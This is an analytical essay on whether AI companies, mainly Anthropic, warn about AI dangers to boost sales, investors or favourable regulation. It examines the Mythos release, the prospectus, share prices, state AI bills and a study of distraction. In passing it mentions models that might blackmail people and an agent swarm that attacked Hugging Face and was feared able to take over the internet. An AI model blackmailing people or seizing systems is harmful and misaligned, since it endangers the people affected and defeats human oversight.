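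Olson calls this evidence "unsettling". She also points to the slick video that came with it and the share sale Anthropic was preparing for, and says it is difficult to gauge how far the company was scaremongering without any insight into the model itself. Sam Altman called the approach "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own soon afterwards. Altman is an odd person to make this charge, since he said on a podcast in 2023 that the bad outcome from AI was "lights out for all of us", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*.

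Mythos is a better test than GPT-2 because outsiders can check much of the claim. A software company that receives a report of a flaw can look for it in its own code. Even if the flaws are real, they could be hard to turn into a working attack, or an older and cheaper model might have been able to find them too. Security researchers can investigate both possibilities without knowing anything about Anthropic's motives.

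The inference from danger to power holds almost perfectly here, because the dangerous skill is finding unknown flaws in software, and any company with a lot of old code would like a tool that does that. This also makes the case nearly useless for judging intentions. Anthropic could not tell Apple what Mythos had found without also revealing how good Mythos was, so it would have ended up advertising its model whether it was perfectly honest or cynical.

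The restriction itself is a little more informative, because Anthropic gave something up for it. Tech Trenches reports that in October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, made months later while defending his company. If it is roughly right, Anthropic gave competitors months to catch up, which is a large sacrifice for publicity. But a product available only to companies like Apple and Amazon also gains some prestige, and early access presumably pleased some very large customers. Some of the publicity was bad, too, because an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, which is embarrassing for a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors.

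### What customers are buying

Olson says that fear "is the ultimate sales pitch" and that it has "worked brilliantly". As evidence that customers respond to it, she cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that people are more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses in their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. On this account, warnings would sell through trust rather than fear, because a buyer who decides that the company is honest also believes what it says about the product's benefits. That seems plausible for modest admissions, but less so for the admission that the product might kill everyone.

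Anthropic's main pitch to businesses seems to be that AI is dangerous, so they should buy it from a responsible company. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News, the Associated Press writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. It adds that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. This pitch gives the company a commercial reason to talk about AI's dangers.

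Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, openly describes a strategy of making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype. His evidence that the strategy works is mostly about recruitment. It comes from a second essay, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Amodei says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice of Anthropic's. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He claims a similar dynamic with customers and the media only "sometimes". Mowshowitz points out that applicants to Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices swayed them.

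Anthropic does gain something when people believe AI is dangerous, but that gives it a reason to warn about AI in general or about other companies' AI. A company that markets itself as careful should be reluctant to announce that its own models might blackmail someone, yet Anthropic makes announcements like this fairly often.

The sales argument fits warnings about job losses much better than warnings about extinction. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* describes a note in which the brokerage Canaccord advises investors to buy Anthropic's shares, partly because it expects companies to pay for AI out of their budgets for labour as well as software. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion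 market while its chief executive called for caution. If AI does the work of half the junior staff, part of their wages can go to the company that supplies it, so a warning about job losses is close to a forecast of higher revenue in a way that a warning about extinction is not.

There is also more reason to suspect exaggeration about jobs. Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, published in March 2026, in which 90 percent of businesses had seen no effect from AI on employment over the past three years. That doesn't refute a prediction about the next five years, but the early stages of a bloodbath would usually show more of an effect. Job losses on the predicted scale would be serious, but they aren't the kind of catastrophe the extinction letter was about, so evidence that a company exaggerated the threat to jobs doesn't show that it exaggerated the risk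 of extinction.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

US law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic published its own on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 percent (some other outlets count 94 pages). The prospectus for SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, or at most 15 percent.

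Many of the risks Anthropic lists in its S-1 are mundane, such as a shortage of computing power or the departure of key staff. But Anthropic also writes that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It admits that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that a catastrophic AI incident may cause more damage than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

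The length of the risk section is weak evidence of anything, because companies fear lawsuits. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The law also gives Anthropic a reason to include extinction in particular. Amodei, its chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and Anthropic's lawyers could hardly omit from the prospectus a risk that he discusses in interviews.

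David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton business school, objects that this is "not an ordinary technology risk", because Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He is right that the content is unusual, though the length is not. But it could either put investors off or draw them in, so the wording matters more than the length.

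In the risk section, Anthropic presents danger mainly as something that could cost it money. Models might improve so fast that safety measures fall behind, which "could adversely affect our business". An accident at another lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic. It is hard to find a boast in this. The founders come closer to one in their letter to shareholders, where they write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is the supposed sales pitch, in which the danger follows from the power.

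Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint from the critics'. He thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and also playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) as ordinary engineering. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

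Anthropic was about to hold the largest share offering on record, and every serious buyer would have an analyst reading the prospectus. Amodei had given the public odds of 10 to 25 percent, but in the prospectus the company told investors only that AI "could" pose existential risks, alongside the usual material about competition and staff. If Anthropic believed that fear attracted investors, it would presumably have given them the stronger warning.

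A defender of the sales argument could reply that Mowshowitz thinks AI is extremely dangerous, so he would find all but the most alarming prospectus too mild. They could add that lawyers make any prospectus sound flat, and that investors who had read the news since September hardly needed the prospectus to learn that some people at Anthropic were frightened. That last reply may be true, but if a frightening prospectus would have been evidence for the sales argument, a muted one must be at least some evidence against it.

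### What investors did

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Demand was strong enough that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, up from the planned 825 million at $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), then lost much of the gain. They closed up 17 percent on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Five days later they were trading below the $83 offer price.

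The 93 pages of risk did not scare buyers away, but that doesn't mean the risk attracted them. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, which would interest most investors regardless of any danger. In Asianet Newsable's summary, the brokers who recommended the shares that week cited business adoption, more efficient use of computing power and the size of the market, and none is reported as citing danger.

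On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent at the opening, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they were up 15.9 percent by the close. The company's value rose by well over $100 billion, which at first sight looks like proof that caution sells.

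But a lot else happened that day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German site for investors, lists two other causes. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its world indexes, which forces the funds that track them to buy, and an analyst had forecast strong revenue growth. There had also been rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The delay itself was hardly new. Tech Trenches points out that five weeks earlier the prospectus had already disclosed a decision to postpone training a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic had listed it as a risk because safety measures might slow the company down relative to its competitors.

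The shares were also volatile before Amodei announced anything. On December 3 they closed at $121.04, up 45.8 percent over five trading sessions, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026), which implies a starting price of about $83. They closed at $91.88 on Friday, November 27, so they must have gained nearly 11 percent that day alone, which makes the 16 percent rise on the following Monday look less remarkable.

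Economists handle this sort of problem with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the rest of the market, subtract that from its movement on the day of an announcement, and treat the remainder as the possible effect of the news. They repeat this for many similar announcements so that unrelated events tend to cancel out. Before November 30, Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to estimate their normal movement, and there was only one announcement to study. The method is also of little use for the earlier warnings, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when their leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, and neither had a daily stock exchange price that could react.

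The best evidence for the sales argument comes from later that week. On November 30 Anthropic had also published research in which AI made progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. On December 2 the National Security Agency, the US agency responsible for codes, urged a faster move to stronger methods. Eight large technology companies joined the call the next day, and Anthropic's shares rose 8.3 percent. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, investors had come to see the company as a symbol of what AI can do. If that is right, they took a danger as proof of power and bought shares because of it, as the critics say. But this is only an investor site's interpretation of one day's trading, and, as with Mythos, the harm would come from a skill that Anthropic had demonstrated.

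### Reading intentions from a calendar

Critics rely mostly on timing to argue that AI companies issue warnings in order to profit, rather than merely profiting from them. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published "When AI builds itself", a report on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared on September 12, ten days before the company launched Claude Opus 5.5, and his second appeared eleven days after the shares were listed. Tech Trenches, which sets out these dates, concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings, but says it doesn't need to because the warnings and the fundraising keep happening in the same week.

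The blog lists five launches and financing events for Anthropic between June 1 and November 30: the draft prospectus, Opus 5.5, the public prospectus, another pair of models on November 9, and the listing. If a warning looks suspicious when it falls within eleven days of any of these events, then 82 of the 183 days in the period, or 45 percent, are suspicious. Three warnings on randomly chosen dates would all fall on suspicious days about 9 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45).

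Nine percent is low enough to be mildly interesting, but it overstates the evidence for the accusation because the eleven-day window was chosen to be just wide enough to include all three warnings. The list also omits models Anthropic launched over the summer, and including them would make even more days count as suspicious. A company that is always launching something or raising money can rarely make a statement at a neutral moment.

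Timing would be weak evidence even if the pattern were stronger, because a much more capable model can give a lab reason to both launch a product and warn about it at the same time. The pattern also has exceptions. In 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the diseases AI might cure and the wealth it might create, which would be surprising if he thought investors wanted fear.

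Altman also spoke of the danger before he had a product to promote. Capital Brief quotes him telling a conference in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been joking, but the remark is evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell ChatGPT. It also suggests that the danger did not put him off AI companies.

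Newport approaches the question of intentions differently, arguing that AI companies should be ashamed whether or not they believe their products might lead to widespread harm. If they believe it, he says, the only moral response is to stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't, he says they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

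This leaves out the companies' stated position. Amodei says that if Anthropic didn't build the technology, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get there first, so it is better to build it carefully than to leave it to others. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient for him, since he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have just sold about $560 million of shares. It may also be wrong. But people can sincerely believe convenient things, and someone who believes this would build the technology and warn about it without being cynical. Newport has a decent argument that the companies are behaving badly, but that is a different accusation from saying that they warn in order to sell.

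### Labs that don't warn, and a public that does worry

Companies quickly copy each other's successful marketing. If warning of doom were good advertising, other AI companies would copy it, and they have had since 2023 to do so. Yet Meta, the French lab Mistral and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all compete for users without telling them that the product may end the world. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has been one of the most vocal critics of people who give such warnings.

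A critic can reply that danger works as a sales pitch only for some labs. A reputation for unusual caution is valuable because few labs have one, and a lab that lets anyone download its models can't easily advertise them as too dangerous to hand out. That seems right, but a critic who says this concedes that customers in general don't pay more for AI because somebody called it deadly. The critic is left with the narrower claim that Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, have found a market for responsible AI and gain when people think irresponsible AI is dangerous.

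Much of the public believes the warnings and dislikes the people who issue them. Capital Brief observes that AI executives seem baffled by this. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. It's hard to say how much of the wider hostility comes from the warnings, because electricity prices and data centres explain a good deal of it. Anthropic tells investors that local opposition to data centres could hold back its business.

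A lab can be unpopular with the public without losing many sales. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers and distributors, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and the people marching in San Francisco don't make those companies' purchasing decisions. A company could reassure a few dozen major buyers even while frightening millions of people who were never going to buy much from it.

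Governments are harder to ignore, because they can stop a company from selling. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Tech Trenches suspects that such a law would favor a rich company over a small rival, which would make it regulatory capture. But a government that takes the danger seriously may go further than the company had in mind.

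Anthropic has already found that a reputation for caution can lose it customers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a national security risk. The company has been fighting that designation in court, and it tells investors in the prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

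## Warnings as a way to shape regulation and divert attention

Critics suspect that labs issue some warnings to bring about rules that hold back their competitors. Critics also suspect that labs talk about extinction so that politicians won't address the harms AI is causing now. Regulatory capture requires politicians to act, so these accusations conflict unless the company wants a law about future AI instead of one about today's.

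Regulatory capture is much older than AI. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets to American meat. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against AI regulation, recounts that when Congress tightened the law in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay for inspection. They got the Treasury to keep paying the inspectors, while their smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements too. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

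In September 2026 President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds with an argument the economist George Stigler made half a century earlier. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, so an industry that asks for rules probably expects to benefit from them.

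### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to illustrate how such rules find support. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they profit when customers can't buy alcohol legally. Without the two groups ever having to meet, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and the bootleggers quietly help to keep it in place.

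The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) recounts his later claim that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies". This is his own account of private meetings, and it concerns what officials wanted, which may not be what the labs had asked for.

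Yandle's model doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. If bootleggers profit from a law, that is a good reason to examine its details, but it doesn't make the law bad. The model also applies to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to comply with AI rules, and his allies include libertarians who would object to those rules even if nobody profited from them.

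A reasonable test for regulatory capture is whether the rule a company asks for burdens its rivals more than itself, which depends heavily on whom the rule exempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every AI company must pay for a $5 million audit each year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25 percent. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and no company spends more than 1 percent.

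The test can miss a cartel, though. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake each other, and neither succeeds. A rule that limits each lab to $5 billion a year burdens them equally and saves each one $5 billion a year.

### Altman's licence and California's SB 1047

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. OpenAI had the most capable model on the market, so the rule would have applied to it first. But licensing is also a classic way to keep out newcomers, because they need permission to catch up with companies that already have a licence. Altman asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source developers. Whether his proposal would still have kept out newcomers depends on where the agency would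 have set the capability threshold, which he left open.

OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't look much like a campaign for licences. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the EU AI Act's most heavily regulated category. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Then in September 2026, in an essay by its policy chief Chris Lehane, the company called for mandatory national regulation and, according to Malone News, endorsed four pending California bills. One section of the essay was headed "Use the window". A company that wanted licences to lock out its rivals would presumably have kept asking for them. OpenAI seems to support regulation most when it is popular or still some way off, which is a more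 ordinary kind of self-interest.

In 2024 the labs had to take a position on California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow safety plans, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Few start-ups could spend that much on training one model, so if the big labs wanted protection from start-ups, they should have welcomed the bill.

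Most of the companies opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), he objected that the bill could burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models. The second objection is nearly the opposite of a complaint about regulatory capture, because Newsom was faulting the bill for regulating only the largest companies.

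Start-ups and their investors also disliked SB 1047. Many start-ups build on open models from large companies, and they feared the bill would lead those companies to stop releasing them. They may have been right, but harm to small companies would not show that large companies had asked for the bill.

### A threshold of $500 million

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

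Anthropic also supported SB 315 in Illinois, which has the same $500 million threshold. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. The threshold protects start-ups until their annual revenue reaches $500 million, an amount Anthropic takes in roughly every three days at its recent rate.

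On this test, these laws burden Anthropic and leave start-ups alone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that onerous rules will "strangle new companies in the cradle", but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue is no longer a start-up. The revenue threshold does exempt a lab with rich investors and nothing to sell, however powerful its models are, but that weakness is a safety concern and has little to do with regulatory capture.

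SB 813, a California bill still under discussion in 2026, would, as introduced in 2025, have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI systems. If a certified system harmed someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would help the company with the most users most, because it faces the most potential lawsuits and can easily afford certification. Of all these proposals, this one most resembles what Andreessen described, although it protects large companies and doesn't directly burden small ones.

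AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The cost would fall mostly on auditing firms, so the test is of little use here. But without some check of this kind, even a fairly worded rule could favour a lab that is on good terms with its auditor.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes well beyond transparency and calls for slowing AI development. In January he had thought a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, attributes his change of mind to the attack on Hugging Face and to the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take control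 of the whole internet.

Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate with governments to limit the pace of progress, under a waiver from antitrust law (which normally forbids such agreements between competitors). Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman matched that commitment and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

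Sacks replied the next day with a long post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", arguing that their two companies were the frontier and so could slow down without a cartel, a new approval process or anyone's permission. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that if they didn't, he would conclude that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or perhaps an election-season ploy.

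The antitrust waiver is the most suspicious part of the plan, but the test can't establish whether the motive is self-interest or concern about safety. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its place and saves money. But people who believed that competition was making AI dangerous would ask for the same waiver, because current law may stop them from agreeing to compete less.

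Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, as the sort of group he had in mind. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A payment that large raises questions about Accenture's independence. If either evaluator favored Anthropic, it might report too leniently on the company. If a law also had it examine rival labs, its bias could put them at a competitive disadvantage.

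American critics give much less attention to the part of the essay that most clearly fails the test. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures fall almost entirely on Anthropic's competitors. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state has a large stake of its own. So does Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has opposed Amodei all year over China and open source, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Amodei may well be right about the security risk, but both measures would benefit Anthropic even if AI were perfectly safe.

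### The November version

By late November, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes an expert who thought the midterm voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". A proposal now had a better chance of becoming law, so it mattered more whom it would burden.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

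- Developers assess a model's risks before they release it, and also when they begin training it and when they start using it internally.
- Government agencies or approved third parties test and audit the models, and the authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
- A lab waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
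- The authorities can stop the training or release of a model whose safety lags behind its capability.

The waiting period would set the leader back. Townhall says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If another competitor were equally far behind but beyond the law's reach, such as one in China, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three-quarters of the leader's advantage. That is an upper limit, because the leader could continue other work on its next model during the wait.

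Audits would hardly trouble Meta, the competitor that Townhall thinks has most to lose. Meta could easily afford them, since by Townhall's own account it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. It might have more trouble with a proposal in Amodei's June essay that regulators should be able to block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that the public has downloaded. A power to reverse releases would therefore work only on closed models, which would give regulators a reason to be stricter about open models before release. That would give Anthropic a real advantage, but it would also make sense as a safety measure, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can recall it.

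Townhall complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which would cost a large company more than a small one because liability grows with the harm a product does. In November Amodei said companies should remain liable for damage their carelessness causes, even if they had followed every AI regulation. He also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. A company trying to write its own rules would more naturally ask for a single federal standard that overrode the states and protected it from lawsuits.

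He also did part of what Sacks had demanded. Anthropic delayed its next model and said it would wait beyond January if its security and safety work wasn't ready. It also began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety, security and related work, on top of several dozen it had already moved. None of these steps required Congress to pass a law. Six weeks is a short delay, and smaller research projects continued throughout, but Anthropic did slow down, and Sacks had said he would take a refusal to do so as proof of capture.

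The basic request isn't new either. Amodei recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. Lawfare, a site about law and security, notes that in January 2026 he wanted fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't at the frontier. This doesn't settle who should write the rules. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI, and one can agree with him without thinking that either company is lying.

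### Where the money went

If labs spread alarm to get regulation, their political spending should support regulation. Lobbying records help only a little in checking this, because companies have to disclose which bills and subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for, such as a stricter law or no law at all. The records do show that OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which doesn't warn of extinction, spent about $24 million in 2024.

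Campaign money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, the best-known network of political committees opposing state-by-state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose chief executive has told Congress that AI needs regulating. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times that amount.

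The comparison leaves out the "substantial financial backing" that Amodei promised in June for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. It also leaves out Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, who has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, according to Townhall. That would be far more than any other sum here. But much of what Moskovitz's foundation funds is research, and it was already making grants for AI safety several years before Anthropic existed, so he can hardly have started funding this work to protect his investment in the company.

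Anthropic spends money to get regulation, which is consistent with regulatory capture. But most of the industry's known campaign money comes from people who want less regulation, and who generally don't warn about extinction. If what Anthropic stands to gain is a reason to give its arguments less weight, the same reasoning applies equally to the arguments of these donors.

### Does extinction distract people?

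The accusation that AI warnings divert attention was already common in 2023. That June, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply, examines that demand. A House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule catastrophe out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds a complaint about whose problems count, citing the misinformation wars that Kenya went through even before large language models.

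In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk divert people's attention from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite all the items in the style of the New York Times so that differences between the groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

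The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of things they were testing. If concern about existential risk drew attention away from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

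One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, but it fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. People who had read the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still pass the usual statistical test by luck. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

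Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this answer. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the findings, in which she calls existential fears "sci-fi doom". It objects to the phrase but accepts the result. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she said only that talk of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

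Five headlines are limited exposure, and people who have read about extinction every week since September 2026 may react differently. Still, the finding fits what campaigners have learned. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a group that tries to raise public concern about AI, tested different messages. They concluded that talk of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This makes it hard to distract the public from those subjects by talking about extinction.

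### Legislators' hours and research money

Survey respondents can report more worry about every risk at once, but a legislator who spends an afternoon at a hearing on rogue AI can't spend that afternoon on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how politicians use their time or how funders divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

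Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. According to this argument, it does so through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate about future AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether it would distract from present harms.

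Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion, but people who doubt that the warnings are strategic think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives achieved that by playing risks down. The doubters also point out that Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were inaccurate and biased, which doesn't fit well with a strategy of directing attention to the distant future. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047.

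They also argue that those effects do not prove distraction, because attention is not always fixed and rules for present systems can reduce future risks too. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think that does nothing to help.

Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers can check the argument without trusting him, and most of it holds up. The legislative evidence is the weakest part. SB 1047 took up months of California's legislative year before Newsom vetoed it, and a vetoed bill uses as much committee time as one that becomes law. Without SB 1047, the legislature might have passed more laws on present harms or spent the time on something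 unrelated to AI. The bills Newsom signed show that extinction risk did not push everything else off the agenda, but it may still have displaced some issues.

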